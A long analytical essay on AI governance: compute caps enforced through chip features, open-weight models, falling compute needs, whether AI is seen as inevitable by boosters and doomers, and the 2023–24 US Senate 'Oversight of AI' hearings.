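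An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit on running speed. At full speed, the same chips would reach the training limit in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, the training run would take about nine and a half months. Aguirre's total also includes the computing that went into any older model that helped train the new one, so that a developer could not evade the cap by dividing the work among several models.

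The chips themselves would help to enforce the limits. Phone makers already build in hardware that lets them lock a stolen phone, and Aguirre proposes similar features for AI chips:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signed messages. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.
- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
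- A chip could stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its permission.

The United States would first tell companies to stop any training run above the limit, then register all large runs. It would negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries that make or host advanced chips, under an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Members would restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out, much as Montreal Protocol members refused to trade CFCs with non-members.

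Rapid growth would help such a scheme at first. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, then a year after the new features became compulsory, about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power would be in chips with them. But growth also makes the cap easier to break. At full speed, the 20 million H100 equivalents of May 2026 could do 10^27 operations in 14 hours. A company with 1 per cent of them, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could do the same in about five months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch many chip owners, including cloud companies that train no frontier models.

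Aguirre accepts that the scheme would give governments so much power over computing that it would resemble nationalization. He also expects the cap to need lowering as developers learn to build more capable systems with less computation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes starting with a training limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's, because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous system would need and current models are already very capable. A limit that low leaves more room for error, but it would stop many more companies from training models, so governments would find it harder to agree on.

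### Downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, and most of the leading ones are Chinese, including GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customize. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

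Open weights are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent workers from being displaced by controlling a few companies. An employer does not need the best model to replace a clerk. If every frontier developer stopped work, employers would still have the models they had already downloaded, and other companies would compete to make those models more useful. Governments could limit the data centres that run such models on a large scale, but they could not recall the downloaded copies.

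Whether superintelligence is built depends less on open weights, because someone would still have to train a much better model. But the leading developers have close rivals. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 was the most capable model for about a year after its release in March 2023, while no model since has led for much more than three months. If one developer withdrew, the frontier would therefore probably advance only a few months later than otherwise, so Borretti's argument holds only if governments restrain all of the leaders together.

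### Falling compute needs

Concentration could also end if training becomes cheaper. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly developers found ways to save computing power. It estimates that the amount needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from 2 to 22 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites this alongside two other estimates, including a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

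Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. These small-scale tests may understate the value of new designs, which mainly made very large training runs possible.

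MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives far higher figures. It estimates that the least computing power any developer has used to reach a given level of capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year.

Suppose some dangerous system needs 10^27 operations today. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, within the means of many ordinary companies, can do about 1.3 × 10^25 in a year at 40 per cent of full speed, so the requirement would have to fall 79-fold. If it falls by a factor of r each year, then

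Years until 1,000 H100s are enough = ln 79 / ln r

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 6.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 4.2 |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 3.2 |
| MIRI, low estimate | 16-fold | 1.6 |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60-fold | 1.1 |

MIRI's figures describe how cheaply developers can match what someone else has already done. These developers know the goal is possible, and they can train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). If a cap stopped anyone from building stronger models, they would have nothing new to copy and their costs would probably fall more slowly. The slower estimates may therefore be a better guide to how long a cap would last, but even by those estimates, a cap kept at a fixed level would last less than a decade.

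Recent progress may have been faster than these estimates, most of which rest on older models. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. It was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by 14 per cent.

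Loss falls both when developers use more computing power and when they use it better, so the acceleration alone does not show that compute needs are falling faster. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the acceleration to two years of delayed research that OpenAI put into practice all at once, followed by larger training runs. That would be a one-time catch-up, which need not continue. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks better efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Broader indexes of capability have not broken their trend in the same way. METR tentatively explains this difference by how well models use long answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår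 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the data because he wants developers to limit loss itself and go past each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on loss would not become outdated as training grew more efficient. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out for Anthropic that it would miss the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

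In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability among open-weight models with the same loss still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and developers might put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could not improve pretraining. Capping several measures would leave fewer ways around the rule, but inspectors would have more to check.

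### How much time fewer developers would buy

Suppose n developers are each trying to build a dangerous system, and each has a chance p of succeeding in any year, independently of the others. Then

Chance that someone succeeds within t years = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

The table uses invented values of p to compare fewer developers with a rule that slows all of them.

| Developers | Yearly chance for each | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Years until the total reaches 89% |
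|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 89% | Over 99% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 89% | 5 |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 64% | 11 |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 18% | 55 |

Two developers need five years to make as many attempts as ten make in one, so having two instead of ten makes the wait for a success five times as long. That may be enough time to negotiate a treaty, but if nothing else changes, someone will almost certainly succeed eventually. A rule that cut each developer's chance of success from 20 to 2 per cent would make the wait eleven times as long, even with all ten still working.

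Real developers buy chips from the same factory, hire one another's staff and use similar methods, so an obstacle that stops one may stop them all. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods can produce the system, and that if they can, each developer has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Each still has a 20 per cent chance in the first year, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is now only about 50 per cent, and it will never rise above 50 however long they try with those methods. Treating developers as independent can therefore greatly overstate the chance that any of them succeeds.

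Other connections make success more likely. When one developer finds a better method, the others often learn it within months. As AI takes over more of the research, each developer's chance of success may rise every year. Closely matched rivals also have more reason to hurry, as in the race to build the atomic bomb.

Closing eight of ten developers might achieve much less than the table implies, because the remaining two could hire their researchers, rent their chips and win their customers. If this raised each remaining developer's yearly chance of success from 20 to 67 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeded within a year would be about the same as with the original ten. A cap on the size of training runs would at least prevent the remaining two from combining all those chips to train one larger model.

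## What predictions of doom and predictions of abundance have in common

Governments will limit chips or training runs only if they think limits can work, and some critics argue that boosters and doomers have both taught the public that they can't. Boosters expect advanced AI to be very good and want companies to build it fast, while doomers think it is likely to end in catastrophe. Critics use both labels far more than the people they describe do. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), doubts that the two groups differ much. He thinks the AI industry itself spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and that it treats technical progress as a law of nature. The AI Now Institute, a policy group critical of the industry, says that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up AI companies.

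Part of this is a claim about what boosters and doomers believe, and several of them have set out their beliefs in public.

### What the optimists wrote

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), is the best-known statement of the boosters' view. Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem, and describes markets and innovation as a machine that spirals upward without end. He also names a founder of effective accelerationism as one of his "patron saints". He rejects technological determinism outright, even though his argument looks like it. Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, quotes him as writing that people are "masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

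Andreessen points out that in 1973 President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000. The United States never built most of them, and Andreessen says it still could whenever it decided to. Someone can believe AI is inevitable and still urge others to build it, as the founders of Mechanize do. But Andreessen complains that Americans held back a technology he wanted, and he names "deceleration" as an enemy because he fears they could do it again.

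Sam Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) sounds more like a prophecy. He lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and says the path to the next one is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He thinks superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024). Three thousand days would end in December 2032. A year later, SpaceDaily reported, he said it could come within five years, or by September 2030.

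Altman also thinks the outcome depends on what people do. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if computing power stays scarce, countries may fight wars over AI and AI may become a tool for the rich. He expects most jobs to change more slowly than people think and says he does not fear that we will run out of things to do. So he predicts abundance and superintelligence, perhaps soon, but he denies that people will lose their economic role and does not predict an AI-dominated future.

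### How company leaders present the future

*The Compulsory Imaginary*, by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, compares Altman's essay with one that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a few weeks later. It treats both as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary, a term the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced for a vision of a desirable future that many people share, that institutions support and repeat in public, and that depends on advances in science and technology. One example is Atoms for Peace, the American government's campaign in the 1950s to present nuclear power as a benefit to humanity. Barkett worries that voters cannot remove the head of a company who promotes such a vision, the way they can remove a government.

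Barkett finds the same four techniques in Altman's essay of about 1,000 words and Amodei's of about 10,000. Each author rejects the role of prophet and then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei, for example, criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that AI could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. Both authors present AGI as the next stage of history. They admit risks but quickly set them aside, as when Altman answers worries about jobs by saying that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. They also make their companies seem indispensable while hardly mentioning them (Amodei names Anthropic only twice).

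Barkett's evidence is weakest on inevitability. When Amodei writes that humanity was already headed where AI will take it, he is discussing democracy and the rule of law, which he says humanity tends towards "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". He could hold this optimistic view of politics and still think that people could stop AGI.

Barkett argues that the essays are alike because the two companies are in similar positions. He accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness. Amodei could have read Altman's essay before publishing his own, and both men needed money from investors. Telling these explanations apart would require more than two essays, by the heads of many companies, including some that do not claim to be building AGI.

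### "If anyone builds it"

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with something like today's methods and understanding, but they do not claim that someone is bound to build it.

MIRI repeats the title in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* and in the next sentence calls for an "off-switch", the agreements and equipment that governments would need to shut down dangerous projects. Governments would first identify the companies involved, track the hardware, and confine advanced work to a few monitored places. MIRI's *Take Action* calls not building such systems "the obvious response" and asks members of the public to press their leaders. In its *Briefing on Extinction Risk* (2024), MIRI says people will survive only if countries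 stop treating AI as an international rivalry. MIRI would have no reason to ask for any of this if it thought superintelligence was inevitable.

The difference is easy to see in a formula. If one ignores other causes of extinction,

Chance of extinction = chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance of extinction if someone does

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pessimist sees a 90 per cent chance that someone will build superintelligence and a 95 per cent chance that, once built, it would kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 86 per cent. If a treaty cut the chance of building it to 20 per cent, the chance of extinction would fall to 19 per cent, even though the pessimist would still think superintelligence just as deadly. An optimist might be certain that someone will build it but see only a 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. The optimist thinks extinction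 less likely than the pessimist does, but only the optimist thinks superintelligence is inevitable.

We cannot tell from a single estimate of the danger whether a person thinks anyone can prevent it. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger could have reached that figure by thinking that superintelligence is certain to arrive within the decade but is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but may not arrive by then.

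A conditional prediction can still amount to fatalism if the person making it sees no chance of meeting the condition. Yudkowsky came close to this in April 2022, when he wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to make AI safe and could at best "die with dignity". Within a year he was calling for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a campaign page, quotes his later warning that "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". His opinion of the danger had hardly changed, but he had begun to argue that governments could act on it.

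### Determinism in three manifestos

The most direct test of the claim that boosters and doomers share an assumption is Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). They chose one text from each of three groups. People who fear extinction are represented by MIRI's *The problem* (2025), which argues that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people. Boosters are represented by Andreessen's manifesto. The third text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms AI already causes, especially to poor and marginalized people. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and whether people can change the outcome.

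The texts differ widely on the first three questions. MIRI wants global governance to ensure humanity's survival, Andreessen wants entrepreneurs to drive growth, and DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. But Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three deterministic, because they all present the future as predetermined if "left unchecked or unaltered by their prescribed interventions". MIRI expects extinction, Andreessen expects free markets to bring prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality.

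That is a very broad definition of determinism. It covers a doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics, and almost anyone else who warns of a danger and recommends a remedy. Neither MIRI nor DAIR is determinist in the stricter sense, which is that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves acknowledge that MIRI leaves a narrow window for action and that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject.

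Their objection that each text allows only one remedy is more persuasive. MIRI offers a choice between a global off-switch and extinction, and Andreessen offers one between free markets and stagnation. Other outcomes are possible. Higher taxes on machines might slow the replacement of workers without stopping research, and a limit on training runs might delay superintelligence by several years without preventing it for good. A reader who accepts either manifesto's two options may never consider such measures. Leaving out the other options is a real fault, but a person can do that while believing that people are free to choose.

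Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments try policies on a small scale, measure the results and revise the rules. This approach suits harms that people can observe and correct, such as a biased hiring program. They concede that it might not suit an irreversible disaster, but point out that most AI failures so far have been visible and limited. That record is reassuring only if a much more capable system would fail in the same way.

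Their sample has one text per group, so it cannot show how common each view is. They also cite a larger study of government documents by Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), who found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments evidently use the language of inevitability too, as well as AI companies and their opponents.

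### Who thinks nobody can stop it

Fisher and Severini's distinction between "transformationalists" and "skeptics" explains why boosters and doomers can seem so alike. Transformationalists think continued AI development will profoundly change society, for better or worse, while skeptics doubt it. Strong transformationalists are certain of the change, and weak ones think it likely. Most boosters and doomers are transformationalists of one kind or the other. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who fears extinction, has said that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in mood, and that he is "mildly depressed".

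Both groups assume that AI far more capable than people is possible and would change nearly everything. Some in each group also think nobody can prevent it. In 2021 Altman called the coming changes "unstoppable". According to Fisher and Severini, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman writes in *The Coming Wave* as though technology grew by its own logic. But he also proposes ways to contain it.

Other people fear losing jobs and power to AI but deny that this is inevitable. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says that humanity "faces a fork in the road", with AI replacing people on one path and helping them on the other. Hardin (2026) announced it in March on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and a coalition that included faith groups, labour unions and conservative media figures. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term dangers seriously but objects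 that debates about superintelligence distract from models that already need regulation.

| Who | Can people prevent it? | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | No, they can only delay it | Full automation and abundance |
| Altman in 2021 | No | Great wealth, with good planning |
| Andreessen | Yes, and he fears they will | Abundance |
| MIRI | Yes, by international agreement | Everyone dies |
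| Borretti | Yes, by regulating a few companies | People lose control and are probably destroyed |
| DAIR | Yes, by refusing to build harmful systems | Deeper inequality |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Yes | AI replaces people in most jobs and decisions |

Borretti is himself an exception to the claim that people who predict doom think it inevitable. He expects superintelligence to ruin humanity, but his essay argues that governments can prevent it. He blames the neglect of prevention in AI safety on two beliefs that make each other harder to question: that superintelligence is coming, and that it would be wonderful if it went well.

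Borretti's example is mass unemployment, which people usually propose to address by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he doubts that a state would keep serving people whose work it no longer needed. He says safety researchers respond by proposing new laws and institutions. He thinks these would fail, and that researchers who consider AI inevitable overlook the only solution, which is not to build such AI.

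His reasoning is sound, but he gives little evidence of how many researchers think this way. He quotes Soares as saying that superintelligence with the right goals is humanity's best hope of filling the universe with flourishing. Yet Soares also co-wrote a book asking governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which shows that a person can want it eventually and still oppose building it now. Anthropic is a better example, because it has defended its work on frontier AI by saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the front. Someone who accepts that premise has a reason to make AI safer and much less reason to try to stop it.

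### Whether the belief serves the companies

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, thinks that powerful people created, and benefit from, the belief that an AI-dominated future is inevitable. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He observes that experts have long predicted human-level AI in five to twenty years, and that the predicted date keeps moving back. That is close enough to justify huge investments now and distant enough to put off questions about results. Executives who warn that AI could end humanity present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. If the investments succeed, investors keep the profits, and if they fail, the public bears much of the cost of the power supplies and industrial policies that supported them.

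AI Now Institute researchers similarly argue that the promise of AGI keeps investment going into data centres and gives governments an excuse to do nothing, on the grounds that if one company doesn't build it, another will. They say it also leads people to treat engineers as the experts on hospitals and schools, though nurses, teachers and parents know more about these places. The term has sometimes had a commercial meaning, as when an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits.

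O'Sullivan's main evidence about motives comes from events at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company had never been about saving humanity, only about profit. The episode shows how much power Microsoft had, but employees might have followed Altman because they owned valuable shares, trusted him, or thought OpenAI without him would be worse for humanity.

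When belief and profit would both lead a person to act the same way, it is hard to tell which motivated them, so the most informative cases are those in which the two conflict. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Ball's article, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". MIRI sells no AI and wants governments to shut down the projects of those who do. A desire to sell AI explains these actions poorly. It better explains the behavior of executives who issue warnings and keep building AI, although some of them may sincerely believe that a less careful rival would otherwise win.

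Critics also disagree about which commercial interest the warnings serve. Andreessen has accused executives who talk about catastrophe of wanting regulations that would protect them from new competitors. AI Now thinks the same talk helps companies avoid regulation. O'Sullivan gives evidence for both views. He says warnings of extinction help companies escape democratic control, but he also notes that President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. Which effect was stronger depends on what legislators and officials did.

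O'Sullivan also claims that fear of superintelligence distracts people from harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments that tested this idea, in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already worried them more. The experiments measured the public's opinions after a few headlines, so fear of superintelligence could still distract officials or funders, who have limited time and money.

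### Predictions that change their own chances

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. O'Sullivan adds that as money and engineers move to AGI companies, other kinds of AI research lose both. If this is right, AGI's arrival depended on what people believed, so it was not inevitable at the start.

Suppose that forecasters publish a chance q that superintelligence will arrive within twenty years, and that people react to the number. If superintelligence were truly inevitable within that time, the actual chance would be 100 per cent whatever the forecasters published. If the forecast mainly attracts investment, the actual chance might instead be

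0.2 + 0.6q

If it mainly provokes opposition, the actual chance might be

0.8 − 0.6q

| Published forecast | Actual chance if it attracts investment | Actual chance if it provokes opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 26% |

The figures are invented, but they show that a forecast can influence events without coming true. When the forecast attracts investment, publishing 90 per cent instead of 50 raises the chance from 50 to 74 per cent, which is still below the forecast. When it provokes opposition, publishing 90 per cent cuts the chance to 26 per cent. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster who knows how voters respond to a published forecast can always find one that will prove correct, provided the voters' response has no sudden jumps. In both columns, that forecast is 50 per cent.

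Countries in a race may well switch suddenly from holding back to building. In a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, so a small change in what it expects of its rival can make it switch. If both governments hear that nobody can stop the race and believe it, both will build, though both would have preferred to hold back, so the belief that a race is inevitable can be enough to cause it.

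There is some evidence that warnings of doom sped up AI in its early years. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but it is well documented that DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized. Both companies might have found money and staff some other way, so it is unknown how much time these warnings saved.

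Belief and money are not always enough to make an AI programme succeed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now points out that the programme missed its goals. Its supporters feared a rival as much as officials do today, but they lacked methods that worked.

Predictions of abundance can also create opposition. Hardin reports that Anthony Aguirre called the movement behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration "an immune response" to Silicon Valley's race to replace people. A company that promises investors an end to human labour also gives workers a reason to vote against it. The same warning can persuade one reader to campaign for a ban and another to start a company. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need funding records, interviews with founders and officials, and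 experiments on readers. Barkett, Oldenburg and Papyshev all acknowledge that their studies of texts do not provide this evidence.

People who predict doom usually hope their warning will prevent it. Kennedy's warning about 15 to 25 nuclear states may have done so by encouraging governments to agree on limits. But a warning that works is hard to distinguish from a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still dispute whether the repairs prevented a disaster, partly because some countries that spent much less also had few failures. If governments stop everyone from building superintelligence, MIRI's prediction will remain untested, and people could have the same dispute about it.

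## The US Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Senators discussed what they could still prevent, so the hearings offer more direct evidence than essays and manifestos do of whether lawmakers believe the claims in such writing or act on them.

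*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies all six hearings, at which 21 people testified over 15 hours. Leach asked which ideas about AI the witnesses and senators shared, and how those ideas affected the laws they were willing to discuss. She chose early hearings because Langdon Winner argued, in his essay on the tomato harvester, that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new.

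### Who testified and what they agreed on

Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented.

| Background | Witnesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| Research, with ties to industry | 3 | Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal |
| Formerly in the industry | 2 | William Saunders, who had left OpenAI |
| Other academics | 4 | Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University |
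| News and broadcasting | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
| Government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state |

She writes that the industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names. Eight of them worked only in the industry, and 13 had a past or present tie to it. Their interests differed. Three of the eight ran small companies dealing with synthetic voices and deepfakes, and at least one of these companies sold software for detecting fakes and could gain from stricter rules.

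Leach then grouped the testimony by theme, in passages of about three lines. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies must build it to protect American values. She illustrates each idea with quotations but doesn't count how often it came up or was disputed. Her study is good evidence that people voiced these ideas, but weaker evidence that the ideas dominated the hearings.

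Leach's clearest example under "AI is inevitable" is William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had used the same image at the first hearing. Leach also quotes Altman, who defended releasing AI gradually rather than building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. She objects that he left out the option of not building it.

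Industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. Leach sees a contradiction here, but the two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that somebody will build AI whatever Congress does, and that bad laws would let another country build it first. Dally spoke of preserving America's lead. Witnesses who reasoned this way thought AI inevitable because of rivalry with China, so Leach's second and third themes are hard to separate.

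### From "it will happen" to a choice of laws

In his September 2023 testimony, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Dally followed his remark about the genie with the claim that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development". Developers abroad could buy from Nvidia's competitors, he said, so rules would work only if many countries cooperated. He accepted that Congress might require licences for AI services in high-risk fields and wanted lighter rules elsewhere. He dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction, because people would always decide how much power to give machines. He therefore thought that AI would inevitably spread but that people would keep control of decisions.

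His claim about chokepoints was doubtful even then, because ASML had a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. The claim also suited Nvidia, which had lost sales to export controls. Two heads of AI companies had already told the subcommittee something different. In May, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said that the chip supply chain and America's power over the companies made global rules workable, even if they sounded impractical. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that chip production had more bottlenecks than software did. Leach quotes neither passage, and both are evidence against her account of an industry that presented AI as impossible to control.

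At the July hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter in March asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and two of the three witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that Blumenthal was agreeing with Hawley that American workers should get jobs in AI when he brought up people who wanted a pause. He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, and a moment later asked which countries were America's closest competitors. Russell answered that question, and neither he nor Bengio returned to the pause.

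The exchange supports Leach's view that a belief about what is possible can end a discussion before anyone has weighed the merits. Blumenthal's reason was also a weak one for a senator to give, because legislators can impose rules on a gold rush, and he chaired the subcommittee drafting them. But he may have been considering how his colleagues would vote. If few of them would have supported a pause, he was right about its chances, and his time was better spent on a bill that might pass.

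The official records contradict Leach's further claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the power of the companies building it. Altman proposed an agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability, and it could delay or stop a project by refusing or revoking its licence. Blumenthal opened the July hearing by calling AI's progress an "inexorable flow of development", but in the same speech he also called for licences, outside testing, and an agency with real power to enforce the law.

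In September Blumenthal and Hawley presented a framework built around such licences. Blumenthal told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that regulation was certain and that only its timing and form were in question. His confidence about regulation proved less justified than his doubts about a pause. He hoped for a law by the end of the year, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the framework.

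Other witnesses also started from a belief about where AI was going, but they drew different conclusions about the law.

| Speaker | What the speaker expected | What the speaker recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Dally | AI software will spread everywhere | Licences for some high-risk uses, lighter rules for others |
| Blumenthal | No pause | Licences for high-risk development, testing, a new agency |
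| Altman | Progress towards AGI, perhaps slowly | Licences for the most capable systems, global standards |
| Russell | AI will produce most American output, if things go as expected | A new agency, and removal of unsafe systems from the market |
| Hartzog | Depends on what lawmakers allow | Bans on some uses, legal liability |

Russell believed the economic pressure to develop AGI was strong, but he still supported regulation. He estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called it a magnet pulling people forward, which is similar to the argument from competition that Barnett and colleagues make. Yet he had signed the letter asking for a pause, and he told senators that a technology responsible for most of the economy needed a regulator. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful may want stricter laws for that reason.

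Hartzog was the only one of the five to attack the idea of inevitability directly, urging lawmakers to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable." He argued that when they start with guardrails, they never ask whether a particular system should exist. He wanted them to prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who had introduced a bill that day to ban deceptive AI content about candidates, asked him why such bans were necessary. So the senators were willing to discuss banning some uses of AI, though they gave little time to halting its development.

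Blumenthal's language changed too. In September 2023 he warned that AI would be even harder to contain than social media if Congress let the horse out of the barn. A year later, in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), a senator, evidently Blumenthal, again spoke of a gold rush but said the testimony had assured him that the horse was "not out of the barn". If the speaker was Blumenthal, hearing from former employees of AI companies had strengthened his view that Congress could still act.

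### Other reasons Congress did not act

Leach shows that people at the hearings called AI unstoppable. She cannshow that this belief kept Congress from passing a law, because transcripts record what people said in public, not why they voted or declined to hold a vote. She also studied only one subcommittee, whose leaders wanted to regulate AI. Senators who opposed regulation, or who controlled which bills reached the floor, may have had other reasons.

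Several of those reasons came up in the hearings. Hawley told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had heard a lot of talk about controlling big technology companies but had seen no movement to bring a serious bill to the Senate floor, and he blamed the leaders of both parties. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that most senators knew very little about AI and were not ready to write a well-designed bill, so he expected "baby steps". Neither explanation depends on a belief that AI is inevitable. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, although few people claimed that privacy rules were impossible.

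Party divisions probably mattered more outside the subcommittee than in it. Blumenthal and Hawley agreed on licensing, but Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes to pass the Senate. Klobuchar warned in July that if Congress did not act soon, cooperation between the parties could give way to partisanship and then inaction.

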